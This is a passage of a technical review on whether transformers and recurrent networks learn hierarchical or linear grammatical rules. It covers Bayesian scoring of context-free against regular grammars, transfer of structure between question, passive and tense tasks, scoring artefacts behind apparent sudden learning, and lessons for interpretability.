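Both studies compare context-free grammars with regular grammars. In a context-free grammar, a symbol can expand into two symbols, each of which can grow into a phrase of any length. In a regular grammar, each rule produces one word and at most one symbol, which stands for the rest of the sentence. The simplified rules of each kind below show symbols in capitals and types of word in lower case.

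```
Context-free, following AGREE-SUBJECT
  SENTENCE          →  SINGULAR-SUBJECT  SINGULAR-VERB-PHRASE
  SINGULAR-SUBJECT  →  SINGULAR-SUBJECT  PREPOSITIONAL-PHRASE

Regular, following AGREE-RECENT
  NOUN              →  plural-noun  AFTER-PLURAL
  AFTER-PLURAL      →  plural-verb
  AFTER-PLURAL      →  preposition  NEXT-NOUN-PHRASE
```

Under the context-free rules, "my zebra by the yaks" is a singular subject, just as "my zebra" is, so the verb is "swims". Under the regular rules, the only symbol left after "yaks" is AFTER-PLURAL, whatever came earlier, so the verb is "swim".

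A regular grammar can keep track of the subject too, but it needs a separate symbol for every combination, such as "after a plural noun, with a singular subject". It also needs one set of rules for a relative clause that the main verb will follow and another for one that ends the sentence, whereas a context-free grammar describes the clause once and uses that description for both subjects and objects. Regular grammars therefore tend to grow faster than context-free grammars as sentences become more varied.

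### Weighing size against fit

For a grammar *G* and a dataset *D*, Bayes' rule gives

p(*G* | *D*) ∝ p(*D* | *G*) × p(*G*)

The prior, p(*G*), is higher for smaller grammars. The likelihood, p(*D* | *G*), is higher for grammars that fit the data closely. Their product is proportional to the posterior, the probability of the grammar given the data. Ahuja and colleagues calculate the prior as

p(*G*) = p(|*V*|) ∏<sub>k</sub> [ p(P<sub>k</sub>) p(θ<sub>k</sub>) ∏<sub>i</sub> p(R<sub>k,i</sub>) ]

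where *k* runs over the symbols that the grammar can expand and *i* over the rules for each symbol. The formula treats a grammar as a series of choices and multiplies their probabilities:

- p(|*V*|) is the probability of having |*V*| expandable symbols. It equals (1 − q)<sup>|*V*|−1</sup> q, so with the standard setting of q = 0.5, each extra symbol halves it.
- p(P<sub>k</sub>) is the probability that symbol *k* has P<sub>k</sub> rules, and each extra rule halves it in the same way.
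- p(θ<sub>k</sub>) is the probability of θ<sub>k</sub>, which specifies how often the grammar uses each of those rules. The prior favors no particular values.
- p(R<sub>k,i</sub>) is the probability of what stands to the right of the arrow in rule *i*. A grammar with more symbols has more to choose from, so any particular choice is less probable.

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the sentence types in the data. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb", which covers "the walrus sings" and "my newt sleeps". The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of the grammar rules it uses, and the probability of a sentence type is the sum of the probabilities of all its parses.

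These numbers are tiny, so both studies use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A difference of *n* points means the higher-scoring grammar is e<sup>n</sup> times as probable as the other.

Perfors and colleagues also include two extreme grammars. The flat grammar is a memorized list of the sentence types in the data, so it fits perfectly but gets very long. The one-state grammar lets any category follow any other. It is very small, but it fits badly because it allows sentences like "sings the the walrus".

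### What an ideal learner infers from speech to a child

Perfors and colleagues scored grammars on what adults said to a boy called Adam in the CHILDES transcripts. They replaced each word with its category and removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated constructions, which left 21,671 sentences of 2,336 types. They gave every kind of grammar the same prior probability, so the learner had no built-in preference for context-free grammars.

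The flat grammar scored best on only the eight most frequent sentence types, and the one-state grammar scored best on 37 or 67 types. From 268 types onwards, a context-free grammar scored best. On the full set, it scored −27,678 and the best regular grammar scored −27,779, a difference of 101 points that makes the context-free grammar about 10<sup>43</sup> times as probable. The regular grammar fit the data slightly better, but it needed 169 rules, while the context-free grammar needed only 120.

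A context-free grammar did best even on the first hour of recordings, made when Adam was two years and three months old. Perfors and colleagues warn that children don't necessarily draw this conclusion after an hour, since the ideal learner already knows every word's category and can parse complicated sentences.

The winning context-free grammars also handle complex questions that never occurred in the data. They can generate "can eagles that are alive fly?" but not "are eagles that alive can fly?", while the regular grammars can generate neither. The context-free grammars have rules for simple questions and for noun phrases with relative clauses, and the complex question only requires combining them.

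The result depends on counting each sentence type once. When Perfors and colleagues counted every sentence, including repetitions, the best regular grammar scored higher (−135,704) than the best context-free grammar (−145,729). Repetition gives fit more weight because the likelihood includes a factor for every sentence, while the size of the grammar counts only once.

Perfors and colleagues then used a two-part model in which a speaker sometimes builds a sentence from the grammar and sometimes repeats one from memory, and the learner has to work out which sentences were newly built. With this model, the context-free grammar again scored better, at −133,659 against −133,958, although the search covered only some of the possible ways to divide the sentences. They accept that a learner may need a disposition to evaluate grammars by types, which is also a bias, though not one towards phrases.

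### Does a grammar with phrases imply MOVE-MAIN?

Berwick and colleagues object that a learner can infer phrases without inferring rules that depend on them. The learner could assign "eagles that can fly eat" a correct tree and still form its question by fronting the first auxiliary. Perfors and colleagues had said that any reasonable way of learning rules over phrases should lead to structure-dependent rules. Berwick and colleagues reply that calling the alternative unreasonable assumes the constraint that the learner was supposed to do without.

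They also point out that regular grammars assign nested structure, because their rules produce trees in which each word combines with everything after it. Perfors and colleagues' learner therefore chose between trees that always branch to the right and trees that can branch anywhere, not between structure and no structure. Perfors and colleagues say much the same in a footnote, which defines "hierarchical" grammars as those whose phrases can appear as units in different places, so the dispute on this point is mostly about what the word means.

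The objection about rules is more serious. Perfors and colleagues' grammars generate questions directly rather than deriving them from statements, so they contain neither MOVE-MAIN nor MOVE-FIRST. Berwick and colleagues propose adding either a structure-dependent or a structure-independent rule for questions to each kind of grammar, which would give four combinations to compare. They don't predict which would score best. Such rules can make a grammar much shorter, which raises its prior probability, but they can also generate many sentences that never occur, which lowers the likelihood of the data.

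Perfors and colleagues doubt that children learn movement rules. That is a fair position about children, but it means their result can't explain why a network trained to transform statements would learn one movement rule rather than the other. Some of Murty and colleagues' transformers had good tree projections but still moved the wrong auxiliary, which illustrates Berwick and colleagues' point in practice.

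### Scoring grammars for a transformer's training data

Ahuja and colleagues applied the method to simple agreement, in which a network predicts the form of a verb from the words before it. They wrote a context-free grammar that follows AGREE-SUBJECT and a regular grammar that follows AGREE-RECENT, then generated all the sentence types that each allows. They used the types that both grammars generate, which are ambiguous between the two rules, as training data and the rest as test data.

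There are two pairs of grammars, one small and one large, each with a context-free grammar and a regular one. The small grammars have prepositional phrases but no relative clauses, and each generates 18 sentence types, 12 of them shared. The large grammars allow relative clauses on subjects and objects, and each generates 180 types, 120 of them shared. The small grammars are about the same size, with 21 rules in the context-free grammar and 22 in the regular one. The large context-free grammar needs 38 rules, and the large regular grammar needs 63.

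| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Prior, 12 types | Likelihood, 12 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The flat grammar gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its log likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120) = −574, the best possible score. The context-free grammar scores 65 points lower because it assigns some probability to sentences that aren't in the training data. But the flat grammar is such a long list that its prior is thousands of points worse.

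With 120 types, the context-free grammar beats the regular one by 229 points. It loses 23 points because it fits slightly worse, but gains 252 because it is smaller. With 12 types, it is still 17 points ahead of the regular grammar, but the one-state grammar beats both. With so few patterns, describing them with phrases saves less than the extra rules add.

Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences of each kind. The networks trained on 120 types made the main verb agree with its subject nearly 100% of the time, and predicted the test sentences from the context-free grammar much better than those from the regular one. The networks trained on 12 types predicted both sets about equally well and made the main verb agree with its subject about 50% of the time, whereas consistently using AGREE-RECENT would have given 0%.

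The results match the scores in that transformers follow the context-free grammar's rule only on the dataset where that grammar scores best. A one-state grammar keeps no record of the subject or any other noun, so it provides no basis for preferring either form of the verb, which fits the score of 50%.

The match is weaker in other respects. A transformer trained on thousands of copies of 12 patterns is unlikely to have learned that any word can follow any other, as the one-state grammar allows. The scores also can't explain the effect of depth. On the 12-type data, Ahuja and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers. None preferred the hierarchical rule, but the two-layer networks clearly followed AGREE-RECENT, with main-verb accuracy near 0%. The regular grammar that represents this rule had a lower score than either the context-free or the one-state grammar.

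### Changing the prior and shrinking the grammars

The choice of q = 0.5 in the prior is arbitrary, so Ahuja and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.99. They also tested 49 combinations of separate q values for the number of symbols and the number of rules. With 120 types, the context-free grammar always beat the regular one, and with 12 types, it always lost to the one-state grammar. These results are robust to how strongly the prior penalizes extra symbols and rules, at least for a prior of this general form.

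The grammars are a bigger worry, because a badly written regular grammar would make the context-free one look good. Ahuja and colleagues used an automatic search to shrink both grammars. At each step, the search tries merging every pair of symbols and keeps the merge that raises the total score most. It stops when no merge raises the score.

| Grammar after the search | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
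|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −984 | −155 |
| Regular | −1,051 | −159 |
| One-state (unchanged) | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the context-free grammar still scores better, but its lead falls from 229 points to 67. (The text of the appendix gives the opposite order, but its table has these figures.) More than two thirds of the original lead therefore came from waste in the handwritten regular grammar. A lead of 67 points is still enormous as a ratio of probabilities, but it might not survive a more thorough search. This search always takes the best next step, so it can miss better grammars that require a temporary loss. Perfors and colleagues had the same problem with a larger corpus. They tried a similar search and a fully automatic method for regular grammars, and found no regular grammar that scored better than the best context-free one.

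With 12 types, the shrunken context-free grammar overtakes the one-state grammar, but it no longer represents the hierarchical rule. After the merging, it allows sentences that fit only AGREE-RECENT as well as those that fit only AGREE-SUBJECT. Its lead therefore need not contradict the explanation, even though the transformers did not follow the hierarchical rule on these data.

This grammar arguably matches the transformers better than the one-state grammar does. It permits either form of the verb in the deciding sentences, which fits the 50% score, but it does not permit words in just any order.

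Another limitation, which the search can't fix, is that the handwritten context-free grammar always has AGREE-SUBJECT and the handwritten regular grammar always has AGREE-RECENT. A context-free grammar could instead follow AGREE-RECENT by labelling each phrase with the number of its last noun, and a regular grammar could follow AGREE-SUBJECT by using more symbols. Without scores for these two combinations, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the agreement rule and how much from the type of grammar. Berwick and colleagues found a similar limitation in the earlier study.

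### Counting sentences instead of types

Ahuja and colleagues count each sentence type once, as Perfors and colleagues did in their main analysis. But during a transformer's training, each of the 50,000 sentences adds to the loss, so if the 120 types are equally common, each type counts about 417 times.

Their own table shows how much this matters. The regular grammar's likelihood is 23 points better for one copy of each type, so with *n* copies its advantage in fit is 23*n*. The context-free grammar's advantage in size stays at 252. The regular grammar would therefore overtake it once each type appeared 11 times. At 417 copies, the flat grammar would beat both, since its fit is the best of all and even its very long list would cost little by comparison. (The choice of particular words for each category adds the same amount to every grammar's score, so it doesn't affect the order.)

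A Bayesian learner that counted every sentence would therefore memorize the list of types, which the transformers clearly did not do. The scores match the transformers' behavior only if each type is counted once, however often it occurs. Perfors and colleagues could justify a similar assumption for people, because people repeat phrases they remember. But in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment, a program generated every sentence afresh, and nothing in the training objective makes the network ignore repetition. Transformers may have some other bias with the same effect, but then the explanation depends on that bias as well as on the simplicity of the grammar.

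### One task and two datasets

Ahuja and colleagues describe their result as a correlation, and it rests on only two datasets. The larger, 120-type dataset differs from the smaller in several ways, including its relative clauses. Qin and colleagues later found that center-embedded sentences and syntactic diversity each push networks towards the hierarchical rule. The larger dataset has more of both, so it might have produced the same result even if the grammars' scores had no effect.

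A stronger test would need datasets for which the two explanations make different predictions. Ambiguous data on which the regular grammar with AGREE-RECENT scores best would be especially useful, because researchers could then check whether transformers follow that rule. That grammar didn't score best on either of the two datasets, so the experiment didn't test this case.

The method also hasn't been applied to the question task, where the puzzle about simplicity began. Each training example in that task is a statement paired with its question, and Ahuja and colleagues say that scoring such pairs would probably require more complicated grammars that generate both sentences together. In such a grammar, MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN might both use the phrases already needed to generate the statements. The simpler rule would then be the one that added less to the grammar, and the agreement scores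 don't measure how much each rule would add.

The scores also do not explain why language models take so long to adopt the hierarchical rule, because the posterior ranks finished grammars and does not account for the order in which a network learns them. According to some explanations of classic grokking, the general solution is simpler but slower to learn. Something similar could be true here.

Finally, a grammar that is short when written down need not be simple for a transformer. Perfors and colleagues could use any sensible measure of simplicity, because they wanted to show only that some reasonable learner would infer phrases from a child's input. An explanation of what transformers learn needs a measure that matches their biases. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* doesn't provide one, because it proves only that weights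 for a hierarchical grammar exist, not that training finds them more easily than the weights for a linear rule.

Ahuja and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that transformers trained on text from a context-free grammar come to represent that grammar internally. Allen-Zhu and Li used data from a single grammar; data that fit two grammars equally well would be a harder case. Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that their own networks contain either of the grammars they scored.

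## Is the learned rule all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

A written grammar either contains a rule such as AGREE-SUBJECT or doesn't, but a network's weights can vary by any amount. The network could follow the rule on most sentences and break it on others, or give the right answer only slightly more probability than the wrong one. Saying that such a network "learned the rule" may be an overstatement.

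Both the learned rule and the bias that led to it can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. The rule is all-or-nothing if the network applies it to every relevant sentence, whatever the words, and the bias is all-or-nothing if the network couldn't have learned the rival rule from any data. A bias that is a matter of degree can still lead to all-or-nothing rules. For example, an architecture might learn MOVE-MAIN in 60% of its trained copies, while each copy follows exactly one rule.

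Four tests bear on whether the rule is categorical.

| What to test | Prediction if the rule is categorical | Prediction if it is a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar words and structures | The rule covers them as well as familiar ones | Accuracy falls as sentences get less like the training data |
| Many copies with different seeds | Scores cluster near 0% and 100% | Scores spread over the range in between |
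| One copy during training | It changes abruptly from one rule to the other | It shifts gradually |
| Several transformations | One category, such as "subject", serves all of them, so evidence from one helps with the others | The network learns each one separately, or evidence carries over only in part |

The answer for a single network can differ across the four. For example, the network could have an exact rule for questions and another exact rule for tense, but no category that both rules use.

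### Unfamiliar words and structures

The early networks did badly on this test. The accuracy of Frank and Mathis's network depended on which auxiliary the sentence contained. When Qin and colleagues had networks copy only one center-embedded structure during training, the networks applied MOVE-MAIN only to similar structures. This dependence on similarity disappeared with more varied training data.

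Nelson (2020), in *Learning Hierarchical Syntactic Transformations with Encoder-Decoder Networks*, separated words from structure more directly. He trained SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs, all with attention, to turn active sentences into passive ones and back. In one of his artificial languages, some nouns occurred only in main clauses and others only in relative clauses. When he swapped the two sets at test time, no network got any sentence right. Yet 80% to 91% of the outputs had the correct structure, and the networks had wrongly put the nouns back where they had always been in training. The networks had learned a sentence pattern, but one tied to particular words.

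In another of Nelson's languages, no training sentence that had to be transformed contained an adjective, so the training examples also fit a rule based on fixed word positions. The test sentences did contain adjectives, and accuracy on them was low. But the SRN and the GRU made none of the errors that the positional rule would produce, and the LSTM made them in only 5% of its outputs. About 97% of the GRU's errors just replaced a word with another of the same class. So a network that fails to apply the hierarchical rule hasn't necessarily learned a linear one.

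Nelson's analysis excludes only rules that count positions. The rule "swap everything before the verb with everything after it" also makes no reference to phrases, but it would still work on sentences with adjectives.

The standard question data can't say much about unfamiliar words, since the generalization set draws on the same 68 words as the training set.

### Does one transformation help with another?

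Even if the questions children hear fit both rules, other sentences might show them that English depends on structure, and they could extend that conclusion to questions. This works only if the learner treats different constructions in a unified way. Fodor and Pylyshyn, whom McCoy and colleagues cite, argued in 1988 that people have a strong bias towards such consistency and that neural networks don't.

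McCoy and colleagues tested the idea by training a GRU without attention on question formation and tense reinflection together. The examples for one task included sentences on which the two rules give different answers, with the hierarchical answer as the target, while all the examples for the other task fit both rules. They trained 100 copies of the model on each arrangement. In another version, they added auxiliaries to the tense sentences ("my walrus does giggle" instead of "my walrus giggles") so that both tasks used the same kind of sentence.

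| Training | First-word accuracy when questions are ambiguous | Main-verb accuracy when tense is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| The ambiguous task alone | 1% | 4% |
| With the other task, unambiguous | 9% | 17% |
| The same, with auxiliaries in the tense sentences | 1% | 99% |

McCoy and colleagues call the apparently complete transfer behind the 99% "likely spurious". The question data include statements to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", in which "do" agrees with the more distant noun. That sentence is also the correct present-tense version of "my zebras by the yak did read". The network had therefore practised producing the outputs that the tense examples withheld, and it may have learned nothing useful from the questions themselves. The tense data contain no questions, so they couldn't help the network form questions in the same way. Training a network on the copied statements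 without the questions would test this explanation.

McCoy and colleagues also cite Kirov and Frank, who found that networks trained on several tasks tend to form largely separate representations for them, even when a shared one would be enough.

Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021), in *Structure Here, Bias There*, studied joint training more thoroughly. They used questions, passives and tense, with 100,000 examples of each transformation, half of which were sentences to copy. Each network learned two transformations, a target and a side task. The target's examples all fit both rules, while the side task's included sentences on which the rules give different outputs. The correct outputs for those sentences followed the hierarchical rule in one version of the side task and the linear rule in another. Comparing the two versions shows whether the network applies the side task's kind of rule to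 the target or merely benefits from more data.

They expected more transfer between transformations that share steps. Forming a question involves moving something to the front, changing the tense involves agreement, and forming a passive involves both, plus deletion.

Mulligan and colleagues trained ten copies of a GRU with attention for each combination. All verbs had auxiliaries, and nouns had up to three adjectives, which makes rules based on fixed positions less useful. The table below shows the gains in full-sentence accuracy on the target's generalization set, in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the other two.

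| Target | Side task | Hierarchical side task compared with none | Hierarchical side task compared with linear | Linear side task compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Passives | +31 | +35 | −4 |
| Passives | Questions | +10 | +17 | −7 |
| Tense | Passives | +16 | +6 | +10 |
| Tense | Questions | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Questions | Tense | +14 | 0 | +14 |

The first row is the best evidence that some knowledge of structure transfers from one transformation to another. Training on passives that followed the hierarchical rule made networks much better at forming questions, while training on passives that followed the linear rule made them slightly worse. In the last row, the rule that the tense examples followed made no difference, so the gain must have come from something other than the rule. Mulligan and colleagues suggest that the joint training data contained a wider range of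 sentences, which gave the networks additional clues to structure.

The first row also means that the networks trained with hierarchical passives formed at least 35% of the withheld questions perfectly, since no network can score below zero. That is well above the 10% that DuSell and Cotterell report for this study, and about the same as their best transformer with a stack. The comparison somewhat favors Mulligan and colleagues' networks, because they had unambiguous evidence about passives. Unusually, these GRUs seldom got the first word right and the rest of the question wrong.

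The results fit the idea of common steps, since passives involve the most steps and were the most helpful side task. But Mulligan and colleagues point out that the passive data may also have contained a larger share of deciding examples, and that passives are rare in speech but were as frequent as the target transformation in these experiments.

Results conflict on how much training on questions helps with the tense task. It raised McCoy and colleagues' tense score to 99% once both tasks had auxiliaries, but added only 4 points in the later study. The later question data should contain the same helpful statements, since a third of the noun phrases have a prepositional phrase attached. Attention might matter, since only the later study's GRUs had it, but neither study tested this.

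Mulligan and colleagues conclude that joint training produces a "gradient bias" and not a categorical rule. Their evidence for a bias is stronger than their evidence against a categorical rule, because they report averages over ten copies of the network. A gain of 31 points could mean that all ten improved somewhat, or that three adopted MOVE-MAIN completely and seven didn't change. The averages show that a side task makes hierarchical answers more common, but each network could still be following an exact rule.

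### When scores and averages mislead

The scores of individual copies look more all-or-nothing. Qin and colleagues' stable runs ended near 0% or 100%, as did most of the six-layer transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained for longer. But Zhao and colleagues' three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, and many of Qin and colleagues' runs swung back and forth instead of switching once.

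First-word accuracy counts a near-tie as a full preference, so a small shift in probabilities can change it sharply. The clusters and the sudden changes within a run might therefore come from the scoring method.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, raised this objection about large language models, some of whose abilities had seemed to appear suddenly once a model was big enough. If *p* is the probability of getting one word right and the answer has *L* words, then

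full-sentence accuracy ≈ *p*<sup>*L*</sup>

expected number of wrong words ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

assuming that errors on different words are independent. For an eight-word answer, steady progress on single words looks like this:

| Probability of each word | Full-sentence accuracy | Expected wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 3.2 |
| 70% | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 16.8% | 1.6 |
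| 90% | 43.0% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

A plot of the middle column alone would show almost no change and then a sudden improvement, but the right-hand column falls by the same amount at every step.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that when GPT-3 models did arithmetic, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at a certain model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly as models grew. On larger test sets, the small models that had seemed to fail completely did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give an answer either full credit or none.

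Some sudden improvements still appear when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability of the correct choice on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and found that it still rose abruptly once a model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism and uses continuous measures taken inside the network, but still reports discontinuities. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested.

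For question formation, Zhao and colleagues also measured each copy's loss on the withheld questions. Loss changes smoothly with the probabilities, and the copies still fell into separate clusters. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single cluster. If all the copies had been near a tie between the two auxiliaries, their losses would have been similar, so the clusters in accuracy reflect real differences between copies.

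Zhao and colleagues found a case where the all-or-nothing score hid clusters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 different seeds, and trained the copies on news text mixed with exam questions. When only 5% of the text was exam questions, nearly every copy scored about 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, but the losses of these copies fell into distinct groups.

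The mean over seeds smooths out sudden switches in single runs, while the most common result can make a gradual change look sudden. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add long numbers. As the networks got bigger, the most common score jumped from failure to success, although the share of networks that succeeded had been growing gradually. A researcher who trained one network of each size would probably have reported a breakthrough at a particular size.

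Adding a third layer to two-layer models abruptly made success possible, though most copies still failed. An architecture can thus have a sharp minimum size for learning a method, and above that size only the chance of learning it changes.

None of this shows whether a single network changes suddenly from MOVE-FIRST to MOVE-MAIN. Qin and colleagues plot first-word accuracy for individual runs, measured every 2,000 steps, so a gradual shift in probabilities could look like a sudden change between two measurements. Recording the same networks' probabilities more often would show whether the change was sudden.

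### Preference or constraint?

Even if each network ends up with an exact rule, its bias towards that rule could be weak. McCoy and colleagues' tree-based network had a strong bias towards hierarchical rules, so it was especially important to check whether it could learn any other kind.

They therefore checked it the same way as the sequential GRU, using training sets that each supported only one of the four rules, and trained 100 copies of each network on each set.

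| Network | Accuracy with either question rule | Accuracy with either tense rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential GRU | 100% | 91% |
| Tree-based GRU | 100% | 99% |

The scores are first-word accuracy for questions and main-verb accuracy for tense, measured against the rule in the training data. Each network learned both the rule it favors and the rule it disfavors, so its bias is a preference that data can override, not a constraint on what it can learn. The strong form of Chomsky's argument requires such a constraint. Even the tree-based network, which comes closest to children in the rule it chooses from ambiguous data, lacks one.

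The experiment shows that data can override the preference, but not how much data it takes. Mulligan and colleagues give some idea of the amount. They moved a few deciding examples, all with hierarchical answers, into the training data for the target task and measured how often the networks got the crucial word or phrase right. The scores below are averages over all the side tasks.

| Deciding examples in training | Passives | Questions | Tense |
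|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 36% | 8% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 91% | 74% |

Five deciding examples raised the score on questions to 47%. On tense, even a hundred had little effect, so the preference for the linear rule was much harder to overcome. The advantage of a hierarchical side task faded as the number of deciding examples increased, as one would expect if the side task supplies a mild preference that direct evidence soon outweighs.

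### What follows for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behavior by examining its internals, and they often check an explanation by whether it reproduces the network's outputs on ordinary examples. For these tasks, that check can't identify which rule the network learned, because the hierarchical and linear rules both fit the ordinary examples. An explanation has to predict the network's answers on sentences where the rules disagree. It also needs testing on networks trained from different random seeds, because an explanation that is accurate for one may be false for another.

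A network can contain a rule that doesn't govern its output. Ahuja and colleagues found a subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule, MOVE-MAIN, inside a transformer that still nearly always followed the linear rule. To show that a component governs the output, researchers have to change it and check whether the network's answers change as predicted on sentences where the two rules give different outputs.

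Researchers who switch off an attention head should measure how much the probability of the correct auxiliary changes. If it falls from 95% to 60%, the correct auxiliary is still the most likely first word, so first-word accuracy stays the same and the head appears to have no effect.
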